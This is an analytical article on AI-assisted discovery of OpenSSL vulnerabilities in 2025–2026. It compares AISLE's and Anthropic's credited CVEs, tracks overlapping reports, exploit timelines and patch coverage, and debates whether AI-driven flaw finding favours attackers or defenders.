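AISLE has also claimed credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs of 2025. OpenSSL's list confirms this if CVEs are counted by the year in their number. Fourteen flaws have 2025 numbers: the one in the certificate command, the three from September, and ten of the twelve from January 2026. AISLE found all of them except the one in the certificate command.

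Counted by publication date, AISLE's share for 2025 is much smaller. OpenSSL published six CVEs that year, two of them with 2024 numbers, and AISLE had found three of the six. The other ten of AISLE's 13 came out in January 2026, four months after the advisory that included the first three. The "13 of 14 in 2025" count is also accurate, but it will probably give readers the impression that OpenSSL published flaws throughout the year and that AISLE found nearly all of them.

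The totals have since risen so far that 14 looks small.

| Year in the CVE number | OpenSSL CVEs |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 |
| 2023 | 18 |
| 2024 | 9 |
| 2025 | 14 |
| 2026, to 1 December | at least 69 |

The years after Heartbleed are a better comparison for 2026 than 2022 to 2024, because researchers were also paying OpenSSL unusual attention then. The project had roughly two to three dozen CVEs a year from 2014 to 2016, and it has had about twice as many in 2026.

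The rise is mainly due to more people looking for flaws, with better tools. New code explains a little of it, since QUIC has produced several flaws, but most of the flaws published in April and June also affected older branches, including some that have been out of public support for years. OpenSSL's rules can't explain the rise, because they have become stricter, as the HollowByte case showed.

The figures also don't match the 43 CVEs that Caswell counted from a year of reports, since OpenSSL published 63 between January and September alone. Caswell was probably counting reports that led to a CVE, and one report can cover several flaws.

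### The flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found

CVE-2026-28386 is in a fast routine for AES-CFB-128, an encryption mode that works on 16-byte blocks. A program can pass data to OpenSSL in pieces, so one piece may end in the middle of a block and the next may be too short to complete it. When this happened on processors with the AVX-512 and VAES instructions, OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes past the end of the input.

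The extra bytes never reached the output, so the flaw couldn't leak data. The program could crash, but only if its input ended at the edge of a region of memory and the next region was empty. TLS doesn't use this mode, and only the 3.6 branch was affected. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, but NVD gave it a CVSS score of 9.1, which is critical.

Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE reported it on 6 January 2026. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it 63 days later, on 10 March, and OpenSSL published it on 7 April. Gaynor is one of the two Python developers who criticised OpenSSL's code in January.

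Fort wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first time the two companies had independently found the same unknown flaw. He said it fitted his argument that the system around a model matters more than the model, because AISLE had been first by two months and had written the fix. He acknowledged that one shared finding can't support sweeping conclusions.

The order of the reports doesn't show which system is faster. AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since August 2025, Anthropic hasn't said when it started, and a slower system with a head start of months will often report a flaw first. Fort thinks Gaynor was "likely using Mythos", Anthropic's restricted model, but that is a guess, and OpenSSL's credit gives only Gaynor's name and employer.

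AISLE and OpenSSL also differ on who wrote the fix. Fort describes AISLE as its author and Anthropic only as a co-reporter, while OpenSSL's list names Fort, Kohout and Gaynor as joint developers. Gaynor may have sent a similar patch that the maintainers wanted to acknowledge, in which case both accounts would be nearly right.

AISLE was probably not the first to report the other two shared flaws in April, both of which were missing checks that let a malformed CMS message crash a program. For CVE-2026-28389, OpenSSL lists eight people, with Joshua Rogers of AISLE last. In its June advisory, OpenSSL named finders in the order they reported, and it did the same with Fort, Kohout and Gaynor. If the other April credits follow that order, AISLE was the last of six parties to report CVE-2026-28389 and the third of four to report CVE-2026-28390. AISLE says that it discovered five of the seven April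 flaws and that others "also independently reported" these two, but it was probably the first to report only three of the five.

AISLE was the first to report one of the two flaws credited to it in June. Guido Vranken of AISLE reported the other, a memory error in certificate status checking (CVE-2026-35188), on 26 March, nine days after Wang Kenaz of the University of Illinois and four days before Aaron Grattafiori of Nvidia. A credit to AISLE names a person and doesn't prove that the AI system found the flaw, and Vranken was well known for fuzzing cryptographic libraries before he joined the company.

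### The finders who followed

Up to 25 August 2026, the finders with the most credits, along with Calif.io, were:

| Finder | CVEs credited | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE | 22 | AISLE's own account |
| Alex Gaynor (Anthropic) | 8 | Inferred from the employer |
| Bhabani Sankar Das | 6 | None in the credits |
| Trail of Bits | 5 | OpenSSL names OpenAI as a collaborator on three |
| Tencent Xuanwu Lab | 3 | AISLE counts the lab among AI-driven teams |
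| Calif.io | 1 | OpenSSL names Claude |

OpenSSL doesn't record how people find flaws. Its advisories credit finders by the name they ask for, along with any employer, and list even AISLE's researchers simply as "Aisle Research". An advisory therefore shows AI use only when the finders choose to mention it.

**Anthropic.** Gaynor reported seven of June's 18 flaws on 16 and 17 April, five of them as the sole reporter. Anthropic had announced Mythos nine or ten days earlier, so AI probably played a part, though OpenSSL doesn't mention any.

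Fort had compared the two companies on the April release, where AISLE led Anthropic by five flaws to one. In the advisory that OpenSSL (2026) published on 9 June, Anthropic led by seven to two. Neither score is a good measure of the two systems, for the reasons already given, but anyone who counts the April score as evidence should also count the June one.

AISLE's and Gaynor's findings differ more clearly in kind than in number. Nine of AISLE's twelve January findings were memory errors, and so were all seven of its later ones. All seven of Gaynor's June findings were faulty cryptographic checks. One was a typo in the code for replacing a root certificate, on which a client's trust in all other certificates depends. OpenSSL should have checked that the old root's key had signed the new certificate, but it checked the new certificate against itself, which made the check worthless. Another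 flaw could make a program using the AES-GCM-SIV mode accept a forged empty message if its authentication tag was all zeros.

These findings suggest that Anthropic's approach was better at finding this type of flaw, or at least was aimed at it. However, Gaynor has maintained a cryptography library for many years, and the credits don't show how much of the result came from the model and how much came from an expert knowing what to ask.

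Thai Duong of the security company Calif.io reported June's High-severity flaw, CVE-2026-45447, on 27 April. His credit includes the words "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" and is the only one of the 52 to name an AI model. A signed PKCS#7 message lists the hash algorithms that its signers used. If the list was empty, OpenSSL could release memory that belonged to the program calling it. The program would later use or release the same memory, which can cause a crash and in some programs might let an attacker run code.

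Unlike January's high-severity flaw, this one affects only the older PKCS#7 functions. Programs that had followed Mráz's advice to move to CMS were safe from it, though they needed the January update.

**Trail of Bits and OpenAI.** Filipe Casal of Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reported three flaws on 25 June "in collaboration with OpenAI". OpenSSL (2026) published one of them on 13 August. In that flaw, a QUIC server did not limit the number of new connections waiting to be accepted, so an attacker could fill the server's memory by opening connections faster than the program accepted them.

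The other two were in the 25 August advisory. One could crash programs that use the Certificate Management Protocol (CMP), which devices can use to request and renew certificates. OpenSSL passed a name supplied by the other side to a function that treats percent signs as instructions. Casal also developed the fix with OpenAI.

The same advisory, Mráz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, credits two more flaws to Trail of Bits without mentioning OpenAI. Casal reported one of them only four days after the first three, so it may have come from the same project. The advisory credits the other to a colleague, Opal Wright. Counting all five as AI findings would be reasonable for a rough estimate, but OpenSSL's record supports counting only three.

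**Tencent and other companies.** Three researchers from Tencent's Xuanwu Lab share credit for two flaws in April and one in June. Fort names the lab, Anthropic and the security company Praetorian when discussing AI-driven teams that had begun to search OpenSSL. He gives no evidence for including Tencent or Praetorian, and neither company's credits mention AI. Red Hat, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon Web Services also appear in the 2026 advisories, which don't describe their methods either.

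Researchers from five universities received credits between April and August. Three researchers from KENTECH in South Korea found a crash in QUIC servers and submitted the fix. Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology found and submitted a fix for a flaw that let some forged messages through. The credits don't show whether any of these people used AI.

Bhabani Sankar Das, listed without an employer, is credited with reporting six flaws published between June and August, three times as many as AISLE in the same period. Someone else also reported each of these flaws. One was a memory leak in clients that check certificate status, which OpenSSL (2026) published on 5 August. Das reported it on 15 June, and Zhenzhe Shao did so four days later.

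Such overlaps became common in 2026. Of the 16 flaws that OpenSSL published from September 2025 to March 2026, only the PKCS#12 overflow had more than one independent reporter. From April to August, 14 of 36 did. Four parties reported the flaw that let OpenSSL accept forged CMS messages (CVE-2026-34182), the first on 12 March and the last on 28 May. Three reported a memory error in the QUIC server within three weeks in July and August. The true overlap is probably higher, since anyone who finds a flaw after its publication has no reason to report it.

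The overlaps in credit also make a finder's share harder to interpret. OpenSSL's advisories for April to August contain 36 flaws. AISLE counts every flaw it is credited with, and if every finder did the same, their counts would add up to far more than 36.

Of the AISLE reports that had led to a published CVE by 25 August, the latest was from 30 March. One likely reason for the gap is that others were now reporting flaws that AISLE might otherwise have found later. AISLE was also working on curl, FFmpeg and Wireshark during those months, and it was reviewing proposed changes to OpenSSL, where the flaws it caught would never become CVEs. Its system may also have found most of what it could in OpenSSL's existing code. AISLE hasn't said how often it scanned OpenSSL after March, and that information would help to decide between these explanations.

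## What the findings say about attackers and defenders

On the day of the January release, Stanislav Fort wrote that nobody yet knew whether attackers or defenders would benefit more from AI systems that find flaws, though he expected defenders to. Three weeks later, Schneier predicted only that both sides would use the new capability.

AISLE can sell its system whether AI favours defenders or attackers, because companies could be told they need such tools either to get ahead or to keep up. Its site carries both messages, with Fort's posts on securing open-source software and an August 2026 post by Ondřej Vlček titled "Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code".

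### Why AI might favour defenders

Fort argued that finding flaws had always been the hard part, and that fixing them is easier to scale up. A fix in a foundational library such as OpenSSL reaches all the software that depends on it. He limited this claim to important projects that people update often.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the library has a limited number of flaws. Attackers can't use a fixed flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. If people remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, attackers will have fewer to find. Defenders can also check new code before release. A reader of Schneier's blog, writing as Rontea, thought that this gave defenders an advantage for now. Another reader, Spellucci, added that companies with secret source code have a further advantage, because attackers have to work from the finished program. OpenSSL doesn't have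 this advantage because its source code is public.

Better tools on both sides could help attackers first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 10%, attackers know ten flaws and defenders have fixed about one of those, which leaves nine to attack. If each side finds 50%, attackers know 50 and defenders have fixed about 25 of those, which leaves 25. If each side finds 90%, attackers know 90 and defenders have fixed about 81 of those, which again leaves nine. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, reached the same conclusion with a more general model in 2019.

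Placing OpenSSL on this curve requires knowing how many flaws it has. Fort acknowledged in January that nobody knew this, and that AISLE therefore couldn't say how much its findings had improved the library's security. The calculation also assumes that everyone installs every fix immediately.

### Why AI might favour attackers

Celos, another of Schneier's readers, argued that AI mostly helps attackers because it can't find every flaw, and the ones it misses are what matter. Defenders run a tool, vary the prompts a little and fix what turns up, while attackers can try many more variations and need to get lucky only once. Clive Robinson similarly argued that an attacker can concentrate on one weak spot, while maintainers have to cover the whole codebase and develop it at the same time.

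AISLE's own benchmark gives Celos some support. Models often found a given flaw in only some of four identical runs, so an attacker who reruns the defender's tool may find something new. Fort's nano-analyzer scans cost little, so attackers can afford repeated runs.

However, one flaw is enough only if the target runs the faulty code and the flaw lets the attacker do something they want. OpenSSL published 82 CVEs from September 2025 to 1 December 2026 and rated three High and none Critical. The three High flaws are in CMS decryption, PKCS#7 signature checking and DTLS, a variant of TLS used for internet calls and other things. None of them works against an ordinary web server. Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports, though, that one of the Moderate flaws fixed in the December release lets a stranger exhaust the memory of a TLS server in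 its default configuration. That can take a website offline, but it doesn't give the attacker data or control.

The flaws published so far would have been of little use to most attackers. This is only partly reassuring, because attackers may have found others and kept them secret.

Attackers can also learn from the fixes. Spellucci thought a flaw was of little use to attackers once the maintainers had fixed it. A reader who writes as lurker replied that many successful attacks happen after a patch comes out and before the victim installs it. With open-source software, the patch shows exactly which lines were wrong, and AI can help attackers read it.

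Some fixes are visible before the flaws they repair are announced, because developers work in a public repository. AISLE calls these flaws negative-day vulnerabilities, and in October 2026 its researcher Dmitrijs Trizna published tests of how well language models can identify them. OpenSSL's new practice of fixing Low-severity flaws in public gives attackers more such fixes to study. CERT-FR listed three flaws from OpenSSL's advisory of 17 November, but the versions that fixed them did not come out until 1 December. Users who rely on official releases therefore had no fix to install for two weeks after the advisory described the flaws.

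The risk is acceptable if OpenSSL's Low ratings are right, but others sometimes disagree with them. OpenSSL rated all seven of November's flaws Low, for example, while SIOS labelled two of them "Important".

### Exploit code for CVE-2025-15467

The High-severity flaw in CMS decryption is the best of the twelve January flaws for testing these arguments. It was the most serious, the mistake was easy to understand, and the fix changed only a few lines.

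JFrog's researchers had used the flaw to run code by 28 January, the day after the release. On 29 January, Orca Security (2026), a cloud security company, knew of no public exploit or corroborated attack. It warned that capable attackers could probably build an exploit quickly because the bug was straightforward and the technical details were public.

Public exploit code appeared within about ten days of the fix. Cybersecurity Help's *Exploit for Stack-based buffer overflow in OpenSSL* (2026) is a database entry for such code, dated 6 February. It only repeats the general description of the flaw, so it doesn't show whether the code takes over a program or just crashes it. In a post of 18 February, Schneier quotes AISLE as saying people had "quickly developed" exploits online.

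There is no confirmed attack using the flaw. In April, Cybersecurity Help's *#VU122076 Stack-based buffer overflow in OpenSSL* (2026) gave it a threat value that, under the CVSS standard, means there is public demonstration code but no reported attacks. AppSecure, a security testing company, also lists the flaw as having a public exploit but not as actively exploited.

The lack of reports is fairly good evidence that nobody attacked large numbers of systems, since security companies watch for such attacks and tend to publicize them. It's weaker evidence against small, targeted attacks, because a malformed message that crashes a mail gateway can look like an ordinary fault, and a successful intruder has good reason to stay quiet.

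The same discovery can help one user and harm another, depending on how quickly they install updates. Ten days is enough time for an organisation that installs urgent fixes at once, but not for one that updates once a month. For a system that never gets updates, AISLE's discovery made things worse unless attackers already knew about the flaw, because the advisory of 27 January described a mistake they would otherwise have had to find themselves. AISLE can hardly be blamed for that, since the only alternative was to leave everyone exposed until someone less scrupulous found the flaw.

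### Who received the fixes

Large Linux distributions were well placed to respond because OpenSSL usually gives them the patches early. Debian and Red Hat both produced fixed packages. Debian's tracker shows that its oldest listed version, bullseye, never had the flaw because it uses OpenSSL 1.1.1.

Smaller distributions may have taken longer. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2026-11352-2* (2026) lists what appears to be the same flaw among 32 issues closed by an update on 11 August, more than six months after OpenSSL's fix. This is weak evidence of a delay, because the list may include issues that earlier updates had already closed.

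Updating the system's OpenSSL package doesn't protect every program on the machine. Datadog Security Labs warns that some software, such as Node.js, comes with its own copy of OpenSSL and needs a separate update. Node.js was safe from the CMS flaw, but the owner of a less well-documented product often can't tell whether it contains OpenSSL, let alone which functions it calls. Scanners usually detect only the version of OpenSSL, but Penligent, another security company, uses the Node.js case to point out that a program can contain a vulnerable version without being open to attack.

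Devices such as industrial network equipment are harder still to update. Their owners have to wait for the manufacturer to build and test an update, and then they have to find a time to install it. No public tracker covers all the devices that contain OpenSSL, so nobody can say how many still have the January flaw.

OpenSSL itself provided no fixes for users of two branches. It had ended support for 3.1 in March 2025 and for 3.2 in November 2025, only about two months before the release. Orca Security expected that both branches contained the CMS flaw and would not get a patch. Users of these branches had to upgrade or rely on another company, such as Red Hat, to fix the old version.

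By December, many users who had installed the January fixes were in the same position:

| Branch | Fixes in January 2026 | Fixes in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Public | None, support ended on 1 November |
| 3.5 | Public | Public, until April 2030 |
| 3.4 | Public | None, support ended on 22 October |
| 3.3 | Public | None, support had ended by August |
| 3.0 | Public | Paying customers only since 7 September |
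| 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 | Paying customers only | Paying customers only |

Of the five branches that received public fixes in January, only 3.5 still received them ten months later. The end dates come from The Hacker News, except the one for 3.3, and are consistent with the fixed versions that SIOS lists for December. OpenSSL announces support periods in advance, and moving from 3.4 to 3.5 is much easier than moving from 1.1.1. But someone still has to do the upgrade, and each new flaw makes it riskier to delay.

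The oldest branches, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, did not have January's High-severity flaw, so companies that had put off upgrading for years were safe from it. But the High-severity flaws of June and September affect both branches, and OpenSSL provides those fixes only to customers who pay for premium support. Debian offered free fixes for its own 1.1.1 package until its long-term support for bullseye ended on 31 August 2026.

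Even paying customers don't get every fix. In June, OpenSSL described a flaw (CVE-2026-42768) that could let an attacker use a program's private RSA key to decrypt other messages or forge signatures. The attacker would send the program specially made encrypted messages and watch its responses. OpenSSL fixed this in 3.4 and later. It said that 3.0, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 are open to variants of the attack, but that a proper fix would change how RSA decryption behaves, which it would not do in a stable branch. OpenSSL knew of no program that would let a remote attacker carry out the attack, and it rated the flaw Low severity.

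Fort's argument holds up well for people who get OpenSSL from an actively maintained system and install updates promptly, but poorly for bundled copies, devices and old branches. A steady supply of published flaws is most dangerous for these systems.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

The defenders' case would be stronger if OpenSSL were running out of flaws. Researchers can estimate how many are left from how often different people find the same ones.

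Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If 60% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the lake's fish.

In April 2026, OpenSSL credited AISLE with finding five flaws and everyone else combined with finding five, with three flaws on both lists. AISLE had therefore found three of the others' five, or 60%. If it had also found 60% of all the flaws, the total would be 5 / 0.6, or about eight. The two lists together contained seven different flaws, so about one would have remained undiscovered.

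In June, OpenSSL published 18 more vulnerabilities. One of them, a wrong length in the code that checks e-mail addresses, affects only version 4.0. The other 17 also affect 3.6, so they were already in the code in April. The maintainers had received reports of nine of the 17 before the April release, so the estimate was already wrong by the time anyone could have calculated it.

Adding these flaws to the calculation raises the estimate:

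| Flaws counted | AISLE | Others | Both | Different flaws | Estimated total | Estimated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in April | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Also those reported by 7 April and published in June | 7 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 22.8 | 6.8 |
| All from April and June in 3.6 | 7 | 21 | 4 | 24 | 36.8 | 12.8 |

As people found more flaws, both the estimated total and the estimated number left to find grew. If the method worked, the total would have stayed roughly the same and the number left would have shrunk.

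The method fails partly because some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a library has ten easy flaws and 90 hard ones, and each of two teams finds seven flaws, five easy and two hard. On average the teams will have two or three in common, nearly all of them easy, and the formula will give a total of about 19 instead of 100. Something like this probably happened in April. Two of the three shared flaws were missing checks for an optional part of a CMS message, and several parties besides AISLE found them.

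Finders also follow one another. The April advisory disclosed that OpenSSL's CMS code did not always check whether an optional part was present. Thirteen days later, two people reported the same kind of mistake in the code for password-protected CMS messages (CVE-2026-42766), and three more finders reported it independently within the next month. They may have found it by reading the advisory or by using similar tools. In either case, they were not searching at random, although the formula assumes that finders do.

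A type confusion like January's also turned up later. In August, Mráz described CVE-2026-63076, a flaw in the code for requesting and renewing certificates. OpenSSL had checked that a value in a message was present, but not that it had the right type. A stranger who didn't know the password could crash a server that used this feature. Ying Dong reported the flaw on 7 July, and Bhabani Sankar Das two days later. The maintainers published a fix on 25 August, almost seven months after they had fixed the same mistake in three other places. BoringSSL's developers searched their own library after the January advisory, and a similar search of OpenSSL should have found this flaw.

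The August advisory contains another such case. In June, OpenSSL published one flaw in the shortcut function EVP_Cipher() and another that let attackers forge empty messages. Forty days later, Billy Brumley reported a flaw that combined the two. With certain ciphers, EVP_Cipher() accepted an empty message without checking its authentication tag.

These cases support Robinson's argument on Schneier's blog that a published flaw still helps attackers after everyone has installed the fix, because it shows them what kind of mistake a project's developers tend to make. Defenders can use the same information, but they have to act on it before attackers do.

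The tools also changed while people were searching. The seven June flaws that Anthropic found, for example, came soon after it announced Mythos. If a new model made these flaws findable, earlier overlaps could not have predicted them. At best, the formula estimates how many flaws a given set of methods can find. It is little help in estimating how many others need a better method.

The estimates are therefore more useful as rough lower limits. By the end of September, OpenSSL had published at least ten further flaws that affect 3.6: all nine from 25 August and the High flaw in DTLS. This brings the number of flaws in code that existed in April to at least 34, about four times the first estimate. OpenSSL was still fixing flaws in December, when it fixed another 16. The fixed versions include one for 1.0.2, so at least one of the 16 is probably more than ten years old.

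These findings don't disprove the idea that OpenSSL has a limited stock of flaws, since its code is finite and every fix removes a mistake. But a year of intensive searching hasn't produced any visible decline, so the figures don't support expecting OpenSSL to run short of flaws soon.

### What shared discoveries mean for secrecy

Overlapping reports are more useful as evidence of how safe a flaw is while the maintainers keep it private. If several honest teams independently find the same flaw, an attacker who searches the same code has a good chance of finding it too. After AISLE and Anthropic had both found the same flaw, Fort wrote that more serious teams meant more vulnerabilities fixed before attackers could use them, which he called "unambiguously good". That is true of teams that report what they find.

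By mid-2026, it was common for more than one person to report the same flaw, and some flaws stayed private for months. The maintainers took 89 days to release a fix for a flaw that let OpenSSL accept forged CMS messages, and three more people reported the flaw in the meantime. The fix for another June flaw, in the ASN.1 parser, came 130 days after Frank Buss reported it.

By contrast, no second finder is known for January's High flaw. Few people seem to have been searching the library with AI at that time, so an undisclosed flaw was probably more likely to stay secret. When rediscovery is common, fixing flaws is more urgent because attackers may already have them, and it is harder to justify waiting to combine fixes into one large release. This also gives OpenSSL a reason, besides saving work, to handle Low flaws in public. A description that reaches users two weeks before the release does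 less harm if attackers could have found the flaw anyway.

The maintainers' time may now limit defence more than the ability to find flaws does. In OpenSSL's case, finding flaws has so far scaled faster than fixing them, although Fort expected fixing to scale more easily.

### Checking new code before release

One clear advantage for defenders is that they can remove a mistake before it reaches users. AISLE says its system caught several flaws in OpenSSL's unreleased code in 2025, including one in certificate status checking that would have freed the same memory twice.

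Some flaws still got through. Version 3.6 came out with two others in certificate status checking, including another that released the same memory twice (CVE-2026-35188). AISLE's researchers didn't report either until March 2026, when the code had been public for months. The faulty e-mail check in version 4.0 also got through. It's a simple memory error of the type AISLE's system usually finds, but Trend's Zero Day Initiative reported it in April. Maintainers use AISLE's system when they want a second opinion, so it may never have checked that change.

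Flaws continued to appear in new features late in the year. One of December's Moderate flaws is in Encrypted Client Hello, a feature OpenSSL added in 2026 that hides the name of the website a user is visiting. According to Linuxiac, the flaw might let an attacker impersonate a server. Five of the 13 Low flaws are in QUIC, which OpenSSL has been extending since version 3.2.

Even so, most of the flaws published in 2026 are in older code. Of the 18 published in June, 15 affect version 3.5 or earlier. This could be because reviews before release are working, or because finders had more old code to search. To tell the difference, OpenSSL would have to compare the number of flaws found in features written before and after it began using AI reviews, but the newer features have not been in use long enough for that.
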